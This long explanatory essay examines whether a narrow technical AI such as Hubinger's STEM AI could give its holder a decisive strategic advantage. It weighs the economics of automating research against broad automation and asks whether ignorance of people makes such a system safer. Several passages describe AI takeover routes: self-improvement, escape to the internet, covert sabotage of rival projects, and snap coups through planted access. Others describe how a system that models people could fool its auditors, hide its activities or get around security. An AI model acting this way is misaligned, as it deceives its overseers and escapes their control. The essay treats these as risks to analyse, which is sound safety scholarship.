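# Decisive strategic advantage from narrow technical AI

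## What is a narrow technical AI, and what is a decisive strategic advantage?

A narrow technical AI is an artificial intelligence system built to solve problems in mathematics, science or engineering, and not to understand or deal with people. An example would be a system that designs battery materials and proves theorems but has never processed a conversation. It might have a detailed model of how lithium ions move through a crystal but no model of the chemists who use its results. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building such systems, partly because an AI that knows little about people should be less able to trick them.

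In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger described one version of the idea, which he called STEM AI (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). He was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Hubinger thought the inventions of such a system might be worth more than the output of any other kind of advanced AI. They might even give their owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. He also thought these inventions could leave the world in more danger than before.

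### Narrow and general-purpose systems

Chatbots and the models behind them are general-purpose AI rather than narrow technical AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines general-purpose AI as systems that can perform a wide range of tasks, or that developers can adapt to do so, and distinguishes them from narrow systems such as self-driving cars. A self-driving car is narrow but is not a narrow technical AI, because it needs at least a crude human model to predict what pedestrians and other drivers will do. A human model is an internal representation of how people think, what they want and what they approve of.

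General-purpose models learn to model people from their training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers collect examples from across the internet and feed the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio over weeks or months. Much of that material is people talking to, arguing with and describing one another. Developers then train the model further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward the outputs that people prefer, so the model learns something about human approval. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they reward correct answers, a method suited to mathematics and computer code. A narrow technical AI could learn from correct and incorrect answers alone.

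A narrow technical AI differs from a general-purpose system in having little or no knowledge about people. General-purpose systems can also be very good at technical problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. The report calls the abilities of general-purpose systems "jagged", because the same system can do well on a graduate-level science problem and badly on a simpler practical task. Such a system still has whatever it learned about people, so uneven skill does not make it narrow.

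### Capabilities and alignment

Researchers distinguish between an AI system's capabilities, which are the things it can do, and its alignment, which is whether it pursues what its developers and users intend. Research on how to achieve this is also called alignment. Suppose that engineers train a system to design alloys and reward it according to how strong each alloy is in a computer simulation. The system might get better at finding strong alloys, or it might find an error in the simulation and propose alloys that score well but crack in the workshop. Finding the error takes considerable capability, but the engineers did not want the system to exploit it, and a more capable system would only exploit it better.

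Writers disagree about what "alignment" covers. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one conception, "task reliability", on which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. On that view, aligning a system is largely the same work as making it more capable. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, mean the harder problem of ensuring that an AI far more intelligent than any person acts in accordance with its operators' goals. Hubinger's worry that a system could advance technology without advancing alignment makes sense only if alignment means more than reliable performance.

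### Bostrom's definition and the six superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala 2018, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*). The definition requires only the ability to dominate the world, so a holder that never used its advantage would still have one.

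A decisive strategic advantage is also relative to everyone else. A wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Decisive strategic advantage*, points out that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be good enough today. The entry adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because the holder may also have to be safe from existing and future attacks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which deals with how other governments might react to an American lead in AI, defines the advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely.

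Bostrom listed six abilities that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world, and called them cognitive superpowers. Katja Grace's guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, summarises them and how an AI might use each.

| Superpower | Use to an AI seeking control of the world |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
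| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. A system that only outperformed each materials laboratory individually would not have the technology superpower.

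Designers build a narrow technical AI to do technology research and leave out social manipulation. The other four are harder to classify as technical or social. Designing a better AI and finding a flaw in software are engineering problems, though many break-ins begin with somebody fooling an employee. Making money requires customers, and strategy requires some idea of what opponents will do. The AI also may not stay narrow, since *Superintelligence 8* notes that an AI with strong AI research skills might use them to build social skills it did not start with.

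The same guide also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who reviewed Bostrom's book and objected to its assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had written that a supercomputer might compare to a human as a human does to a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if the right comparison was an elephant and a mouse.

### Major strategic advantage

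An AI could do terrible harm without achieving world domination, for example by destroying most of humanity and itself in a single attack. To cover such cases, Sotala introduced the term major strategic advantage, meaning a level of advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and kill ten million people or more. The holder of a major strategic advantage could also extract large concessions by threatening such damage, even if it couldn't rule the world.

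The lower threshold widens the range of systems to worry about. According to Sotala, much of the earlier literature argued that an AI might become superintelligent and that it could then take over the world. He replied that an AI would need only the abilities that a takeover requires, which he called crucial capabilities. His examples are biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation, and the first two are largely technical. How good an AI must be at any of them depends on the defences it meets. For example, the same skill at making pathogens is more dangerous in a world that cannot detect or treat them. Sotala's published chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, says that such capabilities could emerge anywhere between near-term "narrow AI" and full superintelligence.

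### Who might hold the advantage

A decisive strategic advantage needs a holder, and the literature has at least three candidates: a state, a company and the AI itself.

Recent writing on strategy focuses mostly on states. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect the first actor to build superintelligence (an AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain) to gain overwhelming military and economic superiority over all others. An earlier version, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), quotes Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who compared a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. But the state might not keep this advantage. Amadori and colleagues also discuss "snap coups", in which whoever controls the AI turns it against the political and military authorities at home. An engineer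 who had planted a hidden means of access in the system could do this.

A company could also hold the advantage. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google bases more and more of its decisions on the advice of an AI built for strategy. The advice makes Google richer and more influential, until it is too powerful for society to stop. Meanwhile, the AI writes code that nobody at the company can easily follow, and this code quietly sabotages rival AI projects until Google is the dominant world power. Sotala classes this AI as "confined but effectively in control", so the company may not really hold the advantage.

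In what Sotala calls the classic takeover, the AI itself holds the advantage. It becomes better at AI design than its programmers, improves itself rapidly, escapes to the internet, gathers resources in secret and then attacks. Whether a state or company would hold the advantage, or lose it to its own AI, depends on alignment. Amadori and colleagues use this question to distinguish the dominance doctrine from the more pessimistic "extinction doctrine". Proponents of both expect superintelligence to be immensely powerful, but they disagree about whether its operators can keep control of it.

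The definition of a decisive strategic advantage does not require the AI to be superintelligent or very general, though most of these authors have such systems in mind. A country whose lead came from a new weapon would have the same lead whether a superintelligence or a system that knew only physics had designed it.

### STEM AI as Hubinger described it

In Hubinger's STEM AI proposal, developers train a model purely on abstract science, engineering and mathematics problems. During training, they use transparency tools, which are methods for working out what a model is computing internally, to check that it "isn't thinking about anything outside of its sandbox", meaning the set of technical problems. Hubinger called STEM AI similar in spirit to microscope AI, another of the eleven proposals he described, in which people study what a predictive model has learned and then make the decisions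 themselves. Microscope AI is meant to avoid the dangers of building agents, while STEM AI is meant to avoid those of modelling humans. He warned that other advocates of the proposals might not endorse his versions of them.

He put each of the eleven through four tests:

- *Outer alignment*: would people like the result if the model really did pursue the objective it was trained on?
- *Inner alignment*: can the training procedure guarantee that the model will in fact pursue that objective?
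- *Training competitiveness*: could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford this way of training without throwing the lead away?
- *Performance competitiveness*: would the finished system do the jobs for which people want advanced AI?

Hubinger thought STEM AI probably fails on outer alignment. The best possible solver of technical problems would have goals that conflict with those of humans, because some intermediate aims are useful for almost any purpose. The hope is that training never produces that ideal solver. The sandbox is not quite enough to ensure this, since a model that considers only technical problems could still create other models that consider more. Hubinger suggested that developers could try to stop the model from doing any optimisation of its own, meaning any internal search for the best way to achieve an objective. Alternatively, they could ensure that all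 such optimisation is "myopic", so that the model judges an output by a fixed standard and not by its later consequences. He expected either condition to be easier to enforce in a model that does not represent humans, because modelling an agent may make a system more like an agent.

Hubinger left the question of training competitiveness open. Machine learning had already made significant progress on theorem proving and protein folding by 2020, but he did not know how well the techniques would scale on difficult technical problems compared with language. He named performance competitiveness as perhaps one of the biggest sticking points, since a system confined to technical problems leaves out much of what people might want from AI.

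### Five claims about its usefulness

Hubinger argued that a good proposal should not only be safe but also reduce the risk that advanced AI poses to humanity's survival. Doing nothing is safe, but it doesn't reduce the danger from everyone else's AI. He suggested that a proposal might reduce the risk by providing a model of how to build safe advanced AI, by being powerful enough to help with later alignment research, or by granting a decisive strategic advantage that its holder could use to reduce the risk. His discussion of STEM AI's usefulness can be summarized in five claims.

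1. Technical problems alone could yield huge benefits. Protein folding and nanotechnology are his examples, and he thought that the economic gains "could easily surpass those from any other form of advanced AI". Cures for major illnesses would be among the gains to society.
2. Benefits on this scale could give somebody a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The holder could use that advantage to invest heavily in aligning other forms of advanced AI, ones able to do the work that STEM AI cannot.
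4. STEM AI advances technology without advancing the understanding of alignment. The result could be what Bostrom calls a vulnerable world, in which the new technology makes advanced AI much easier to build and no more likely to be aligned.
5. STEM AI cannot do the alignment research itself. What makes it safe is that it does not think about humans "in any way", and aligning an AI with humans means thinking about them.

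Hubinger says that the benefits, the advantage and the investment "could" follow, but he states without qualification that STEM AI "can't be used to do alignment work", which he says is true of none of the other ten proposals. He doesn't say who would hold the advantage. Presumably it would be a state or a company, since the holder is supposed to use the advantage to align other systems.

Hubinger allowed for one possible exception to the last two claims. Developers might use STEM AI to develop technologies that could help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain as software. He called it "quite unclear" to what extent this would be possible, or would help with alignment if it were.

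## Which benefits of advanced AI are technological, and which are social?

Hubinger thought that AI that only solves technical problems could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. Whether he was right depends on how much of what people want from AI is technical, and on how valuable the technical part is if people have to do the rest themselves.

### A test for sorting benefits

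A benefit is technological if a system could both produce the result and check its quality without a human model, meaning a model of human minds. If either step requires one, the benefit is at least partly social. A model of the human liver doesn't count as a human model, so a system could have a lot of medical knowledge and still count as technical.

Suppose a chemist wants an enzyme that breaks down a certain plastic. An AI system can search for one using only knowledge of molecules, and a laboratory can measure how quickly the plastic disappears. Teaching a child fractions, however, requires working out what the child has misunderstood, and the teaching succeeds when the child understands it.

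| Benefit | What producing it takes | How to check it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein design | Chemistry and biology | Measure whether the protein folds and binds as intended | Technological |
| Energy | Physics and materials science | Measure power output, losses and lifetime | Technological |
| Software | Logic for a compiler; knowledge of users for a shopping app | Automated tests for the compiler; customers' reactions for the app | Either |
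| Teaching | Knowing what a pupil misunderstands | Find out whether the pupil now understands | Social |
| Management | Knowing what staff can do and what motivates them | See whether they work well together and stay | Social |
| Diplomacy | Knowing what each government wants and fears | See whether the parties accept the agreement and keep it | Social |
| Persuasion | Knowing what an audience believes and cares about | Count the votes, sales or donations | Social |

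Persuasion shows why the test needs both parts. A charity can judge a fundraising letter by adding up the donations, which takes no insight into donors, but writing a good letter does. The same is true of advertising. If developers rewarded a system for the money its letters raised, it would probably learn about donors whether or not anyone intended it to.

The answer also depends on how finely one describes the benefit. A new reactor design is technological, but using it requires a town to accept the reactor, which is a social problem. An antidepressant's effect on a receptor is technological, but finding out whether the drug works requires patients to report how they feel and somebody to interpret the reports. Even with a battery, a person has to decide how much extra cost is worth a lower risk of fire. Once engineers have written that decision into a specification, a system with no knowledge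 of people can work to it.

A narrow technical AI would not provide the benefits in the last four rows of the table, some of which are large. For example, a health service could use a persuasive AI to encourage vaccination, and a good automated teacher could reach children who have no school. Hubinger deliberately excludes these benefits from his design for safety.

### One drug, ten years

Most of the benefits people hope for from AI need technical and social work in sequence. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, the economist Benjamin Jones (2026) compared research to walking down a corridor of closed doors. Researchers choose a door, open it at some expense, and usually find a broom closet. DeepMind's materials system GNoME in effect labeled many of the doors by proposing about ten times as many stable materials as chemists already knew,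 and its protein system AlphaFold did something similar for protein shapes. Researchers still have to open the doors, and Jones said that designing a drug takes many further steps after its developers know the protein's shape, a lot of them experimental. He didn't expect AlphaFold to make cancer drug discovery ten times faster.

Suppose a hypothetical drug takes 10 years to reach patients, with 4 years for design and 6 for trials, approval and uptake. If a narrow technical AI makes design 100 times faster, design takes 0.04 years, or about two weeks, but the drug still takes 6.04 years to reach patients.

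| Design becomes | Design takes | Whole process takes | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 2 years | 8 years | 1.25 times |
| 10 times faster | 0.4 years | 6.4 years | 1.56 times |
| 100 times faster | 0.04 years | 6.04 years | 1.66 times |
| Instant | 0 | 6 years | 1.67 times |

The general rule is Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer would help less than people expected. If a fraction *p* of the original time becomes *k* times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

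overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

For the drug, *p* is 0.4 and *k* is 100. However large *k* grows, the speed-up can't exceed 1 / (1 − *p*), which is 1.67 here. This limit depends only on the share of the work that the AI doesn't speed up, however capable the AI is.

Eventually, then, it makes more sense to shorten the other stages than to improve the AI. Making design 100 times faster instead of 10 times faster saves a little over four months. Once design takes two weeks, further advances in design can save at most two weeks, but a regulator and a hospital network could save two years by shortening the other stages by a third. AI can speed up a field more when nearly all of the work is technical. If calculation took 99% of the time, speeding it up could make the whole process at most 100 times faster. Parts of pure mathematics may be like this, because a computer can check a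 proof and no human trials are needed.

Only part of the six years goes to social work, such as recruiting patients, satisfying a regulator and convincing doctors to prescribe the drug. Researchers also have to wait to see whether the drug prevents heart attacks over five years, and a general-purpose AI with excellent social skills would have to wait as long as a narrow one. A comparison between the two should count against the narrow system only the delays that an understanding of people could shorten.

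Amdahl's law also leaves some things out. It assumes that the other stages take as long as before, but a better drug might shorten them, because a smaller trial can detect a very strong effect. It gives the delay for one drug, not the number of drugs a company can develop at once. With instant design, a company could send many more candidates into trials, at least until it ran out of patients or money. The law also measures time, whereas Hubinger's claim was about value, and a cure for Alzheimer's disease would still be valuable if it took six years to arrive.

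Benjamin Jones thinks research as a whole behaves much like the drug. In work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, he found that progress in science and invention resembles a harmonic average of how well researchers do each task, so the tasks they do worst matter most. If researchers became infinitely good at half of their tasks and no better at the other half, overall progress would only double. Amdahl's law gives the same answer when *p* is one half. Jones gives computers as an example from the wider economy. Over about fifty years, the amount of calculation a dollar buys grew by a factor of roughly 10^17 and computers spread into almost every workplace, while total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) roughly tripled.

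### Code and finished software

Software development offers a way to check this reasoning, because AI has already made one stage of it much faster. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with records of which AI tools they used. They matched developers who adopted a tool with similar developers and compared their later outcomes. The outcome closest to writing code was the number of commits (saved sets of changes to a program). Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive coding agents brought the cumulative gain to 140%, and adding agents that work by themselves brought it to 180%.

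The gains were smaller at each stage closer to the user. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of commits rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. For the interactive agents alone, IT Brew reports the figures as 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests (proposals to merge a change into the main program) and 20% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps and no rise in total usage.

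Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much faster coding alone could increase releases. If commits measure coding speed, the 180% gain in coding and the 30% gain in releases are consistent with writing code being about 36% of the work of getting a release out. In that case, instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. The calculation is crude, since an AI tool may encourage programmers to save smaller changes more often, and firms have had little time to reorganise around the newest agents. Other stages, such as testing, may also speed up as the tools improve.

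Testing and reviewing code are mostly technical, so not all of the missing 150 percentage points are social. The flat usage figure is harder to attribute to technical limits, because people have a limited number of hours to spend on apps and better code doesn't give them more. Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and above 1 a producer could in principle do without one of them. An estimate of 0.25 means that more AI is a poor replacement for the people who decide what to build and whether it is ready.

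### Research or broad automation

Several heads of AI companies expect most of the value of AI to come through research. The best-known statement of this view is "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, the essay lists five ways AI could benefit humanity, and three of them are research in biology, neuroscience and economics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has spoken of curing all diseases and "solving energy". Sam Altman of OpenAI expects AI's effect on scientific progress to surpass all its other effects.

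Amodei describes the AI he has in mind as a "country of geniuses in a data center". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) describes a scenario in which billions of virtual research assistants, running 100 times faster than people, automate most cognitive work and invent better chips, robots and medical technologies. The robots then automate physical work. Such assistants would be general-purpose systems. A narrow technical AI could contribute to the biology and the chips, but economics and the part of neuroscience that deals with patients' thoughts and feelings are about people.

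Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in their 2025 Epoch article that the research view is wrong even for general-purpose systems. They start with the sources of past growth. American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. About half of that came from capital deepening, which means giving each worker more equipment, and about 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 of those points to privately funded research and development, and Erdil and Barnett add about as much again for public research, using an estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens. Research therefore accounts for about 0.4 points a year, which is half of the growth in total factor productivity but only about a fifth of the growth in labour productivity. They attribute the rest of the growth in total factor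 productivity to factors such as better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, and Epoch AI estimates that a given percentage increase in labour raises output about five times as much as the same increase in research. Anyone who wanted the most economic value from AI would therefore use it for the work the economy currently spends most on. The larger economy could then reinvest its output and grow even faster.

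Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology able to automate all research, and used for nothing else, would likely add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. That would be an enormous gain by historical standards, and it is close to what Hubinger hoped for. But they dispute that research would be the best use of a technology that could also do other work. They do not deny that new technology is essential to long-run growth. Their figure is for explicit research and development, and technological progress also depends on the factories, instruments, infrastructure and ordinary labour that let people run experiments and put the results to use.

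American income per person has grown about eighteen- to twentyfold since 1870, and Benjamin Jones credits most of that rise to new and better ways of doing things. A trip from Illinois to California once took five or six months by covered wagon and now takes under five hours by jet, a gain that more wagons could not have produced. In growth accounting, though, an airline's purchase of jets counts as capital investment, so some of the growth that Erdil and Barnett attribute to capital deepening was possible only because someone had invented the machines.

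Critics also object that the accounts measure money, and a cure for cancer would be worth far more to the people it saved than it would add to output. Erdil and Barnett point out that programming tools and laboratory equipment have automated parts of research without causing an explosion of discoveries, but coding agents only recently became good, so this history may be a poor guide to what comes next. Research might also be among the first jobs that firms automate, because researchers are expensive. Mistakes are also easier to tolerate in research than in surgery, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones.

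Erdil and Barnett expect the opposite order, with AI automating ordinary jobs before research, because they think a researcher's job requires too many different skills. They took 14 tasks of medical scientists from a US occupational survey and guessed that six need only abstract reasoning, meaning language, logic and mathematics. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. Most of the other eight involve handling samples, running instruments or directing studies.

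Of the six tasks that Epoch AI counts as abstract reasoning, five are teaching, writing articles, applying for grants, advising other professionals and conferring with health departments. These consist largely of explaining things to people or winning their agreement, so they count as social under the sorting test. Only the sixth, standardising drug dosages and manufacturing procedures, is clearly technical. Preparing tissue samples and operating an electron microscope, however, require manual work but no insight into anyone's mind. A narrow technical AI with good laboratory robots might therefore do much of the bench work but still need a person to apply for grants.

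Hubinger's comparison also has a problem that doesn't depend on economics. A general-purpose model with the same technical skill could produce every invention that STEM AI could, and could also teach and negotiate. STEM AI could be worth more only if it were considerably better at the technical work, arrived sooner, or were safe to use where the general-purpose model was not.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the whole economy as a set of essential tasks, any one of which can hold back total output if it is done poorly. People do some tasks and machines do others, and automation means moving a task from people to machines. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so even an infinite amount of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another.

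They begin by asking how much richer the economy would be if machines became infinitely good at some group of tasks and nothing else changed. Let *c* be the share of GDP that currently pays for those tasks, and σ the elasticity of substitution. Output is then multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − *c*)) ^ (σ / (1 − σ))

When σ is one half, the exponent is 1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's ceiling. When σ is below one half, the gain is smaller than under Amdahl's law.

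| What becomes infinitely productive | Share of GDP | Gain if σ = 0.25 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive labour | One third | 14% | 50% | 238% |

The results depend heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for most of their work, which is near the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software. The calculation is also pessimistic in that it holds the output of all other tasks fixed. In practice, many of the programmers and analysts whom machines replaced would move to tasks that machines could not do.

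The full model lets automation spread over time. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and some of those tasks help produce new ideas. Jones and Tonetti ran the model under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. If machines keep improving at the rate typical of American business since 1950, growth speeds up, but very slowly. In their January 2026 draft, income per person was 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. They lowered the 2060 figure to 13% in their March revision. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a human.

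No real economy will have infinite income, so that result mainly shows that the model is being used outside the range where it is valid. The slower projection has weaknesses too. Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks industry had automated in each period by asking ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement". When they halved the measured rate of automation, the estimated lead of machines over people in private business fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The drafts include a warning that the numbers may change, and they have changed. By May, the chart in Charles Jones's slides showed growth of 13% by 2040 in the fast scenario.

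Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Charles Jones, rejects even the fast scenario as too slow and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The post argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, and expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030. Energy and other physical inputs would still limit growth. The logic is sound, and Jones and Tonetti's own model produces explosive growth once machines can do everything. The date is much less secure, because it assumes that AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests will extend to physical work and that the remaining problems in robotics are ordinary engineering.

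A narrow technical AI couldn't take over every task. Jones and Tonetti give five examples of work that people may go on doing for decades: caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. A narrow technical AI might design a robot electrician, but caring for the patient, teaching the children and negotiating the deal require a model of people, which its designers have left out. Unless some other AI does such work, an economy with narrow technical AI resembles the version of the economic model in which machines never take over certain tasks. If 5% of tasks stayed with people and machines became infinitely good at the other 95%, output would rise about 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3. After that, output could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining tasks.

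A 3.6-fold rise would still be a huge benefit, and people would be doing the remaining work in a much richer world. But the model suggests that automating a wide range of tasks matters more than performing a few extremely well. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American business would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity if it had automated no further tasks after 1950, even if the machines it already used had kept improving. With their most cautious choice of σ, the loss is still 57%.

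### Economic value and strategic value

These estimates all concern economic output, which is a poor guide to power. Benjamin Jones notes that people spend far more on restaurant meals than on computers, but computers matter more to an army. Spending on computers is low partly because they became so cheap. A technology can be widespread and indispensable to an army yet account for only a few per cent of GDP. Automating research on chips, cyberattacks or weapons might therefore strengthen a state against its rivals more than broad automation would, even if broad automation did more for consumers.

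Charles Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damage to one link can severely harm the whole chain. In his example, a malicious user could use an AI with superhuman skill at software engineering to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Yet he estimates that infinite software would make the United States only about 2% richer.

The drug took six years after its design was finished, partly because regulators had to approve it and doctors and patients had to accept it. A cyberattack doesn't need its victims' approval, so although the attacker may have a lot of building, testing and training to do before a new weapon is useful, several of the social steps that slow a medicine don't apply. A narrow technical AI could fall well short of the economic gains Hubinger imagined and still produce something that changes the balance of power.

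## Can an AI be strong in science without learning about people, and would that make it safer?

A narrow technical AI would have to become very good at science while learning little about people. Hubinger referred readers to *Thoughts on Human Models* for the argument that this ignorance would make it safer. Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the essay in 2019.

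### Why ignorance of people might help

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people want on reflection from how people judge whether they are getting it, such as by approving or rejecting a proposal. A system that models people usually learns how they judge. Approval is a reasonable guide to what people want, but a system that searches hard for outputs people will approve of may find some they would reject if they understood them better. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target.

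The main example is a city that asks an advanced AI to design its mass transit system. The engineers don't fully trust the AI, so they first test it on data from an invented city, then from a second, stranger invented city. Each time, the design looks sensible and comes with supporting figures and arguments. The engineers must then decide whether to use the AI for the real city.

Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether engineers can trust their own judgment of an AI's designs depends heavily on whether the AI models people. If it knows about trains and tunnels but not about engineers, its designs will probably look good only if they are good. An AI that also knows how engineers judge designs could produce one that convinces them without being good. If convincing designs are easier to find than good ones, the engineers should expect to be fooled.

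To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose that half of each AI's designs are good and that the engineers approve 90% of the good ones. The two AIs differ only in how often the engineers approve their bad designs.

| | Bad designs approved | Chance that an approved design is good |
|---|---|---|
| AI without a human model | 20% | 82% |
| AI with a human model | 80% | 53% |

If the engineers approve a design, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 82% for the first AI, but only to 53% for the second. In the essay's terms, the first audit is more independent because the AI's output shares less information with the human judgement used to check it. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the second AI to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. The student's marks go up, but they become a worse measure of what the student has learned.

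An audit is never completely independent, even if the AI knows nothing about its auditors. When engineers reject a design, they change the AI and try again. After enough attempts, they may end up with a version whose flaws they can't see. The essay treats this as a weaker pressure because it acts only when the engineers revise the AI. An AI with a model of humans could look for convincing outputs every time it runs.

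The same argument applies to things the AI does unasked, such as hiding its activities or getting around security measures. A good model of human psychology would help it predict which mistakes its operators will make and what they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant describe human modelling as "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small error in building a system that models people might produce one that manipulates them.

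Programming errors are also more dangerous in a system that represents human values. If a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of the objective, the system would minimise what it should maximise. A puzzle-solving system would avoid solving puzzles, but a system that accurately represents what people care about would work towards whatever they most want to avoid. Even if the system were programmed correctly, an outsider might be able to extract concessions from it by threatening the people it is meant to protect.

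The essay also gives two reasons that are more speculative. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that predicts agents might come to contain agents with aims of their own. The essay suggests that human modelling adds only a little to the second risk.

These arguments compare one system with another, and none shows that a system ignorant of people would be safe. A transit design could contain an error that no engineer notices, and a tunnel could collapse even though nobody was deceived.

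### What the system would have to do without

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models is difficult, partly because it makes tasks harder to specify. An AI that understands people can work out roughly what they mean by a good transit system. For an AI that doesn't, engineers would have to write down everything that matters, including cost, noise, safety and access for people in wheelchairs. If they forgot noise, the AI might run trains past bedrooms all night to save a little money. They also ask how people would use a solution to a purely technical problem, such as theorem proving, to bring about a better future.

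Technical problems also contain information about people. A transit network exists to carry passengers, so it is hard to describe a transit problem without describing them. Even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer. Mathematics textbooks include problems about children sharing sweets and commuters catching trains, and a model trained on enough of these could learn a little about children and commuters.

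The last difficulty is that a system that avoided learning about people might reason less well. Some of what makes people good at science may be hard to separate from the rest of how they think. If so, a system that learned from people how to reason would also learn about their preferences.

Rohin Shah, another DeepMind researcher, disagreed with Garrabrant about how promising the approach was. Two years after the essay, they discussed it, focusing on how developers supervise a system's reasoning. Developers can reward a system only for its results, or also for how it reached them. Results in physics can be almost independent of people, since developers can check whether a measurement matches the prediction. Feedback on reasoning requires somebody to judge whether each step was acceptable, and the system can learn about that person's judgement. Shah guessed that such feedback might increase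 the human information in a physics system tenfold, though he said he had made up the number. It would make almost no difference in marketing, because the task is about people anyway.

Developers who want to keep a system ignorant of people may therefore have to give up human supervision of its reasoning, even though Shah thought such supervision could greatly improve safety. A system that learns to reason from feedback only on its answers might reason in ways nobody understands.

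Garrabrant accepted that this was a real risk, but he saw little hope that inspectors could tell whether a very capable system thinking about people was helping those people or manipulating them. He expected that with enough work, inspectors might learn to tell whether the system was thinking about physics or about people. A ban on all thought about people might therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation. Shah was more optimistic about inspection and thought that plans using human feedback were far more likely to work overall.

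Shah thought a technical system might be the safer choice while it was only somewhat smarter than people, but much more frightening beyond that. If its goals required more resources, it would have a reason to learn about the people who controlled them, and it might learn very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that a system's ignorance of people could protect them only for a time. He also worried that powerful systems might need to reason about agents in general. Such a system could perhaps plan against its operators without knowing that they were human.

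This disagreement depends on how well inspection tools will work on systems that do not yet exist. Garrabrant and Shah both thought a technical system without human models was unlikely to be enough. Garrabrant still wanted people to study the approach because he found the alternatives unpromising too. Shah wouldn't have put resources into it, although he favoured pushing AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

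### Why a sandbox is not enough

The sandbox in Hubinger's proposal does not stop a model from creating other models that think beyond it.

Suppose a narrow system designs software to balance supply and demand on an electricity grid. It tries millions of programs in a simulation and keeps the one that wastes the least power, handling only voltages, loads and losses. But the chosen program keeps learning from meter readings, which on a real grid depend on when people cook, sleep and go on holiday. It gradually builds a model of the households, and if it can also set prices, it learns how to change what they do. Inspectors who examined the original system would have found no representation of people in it.

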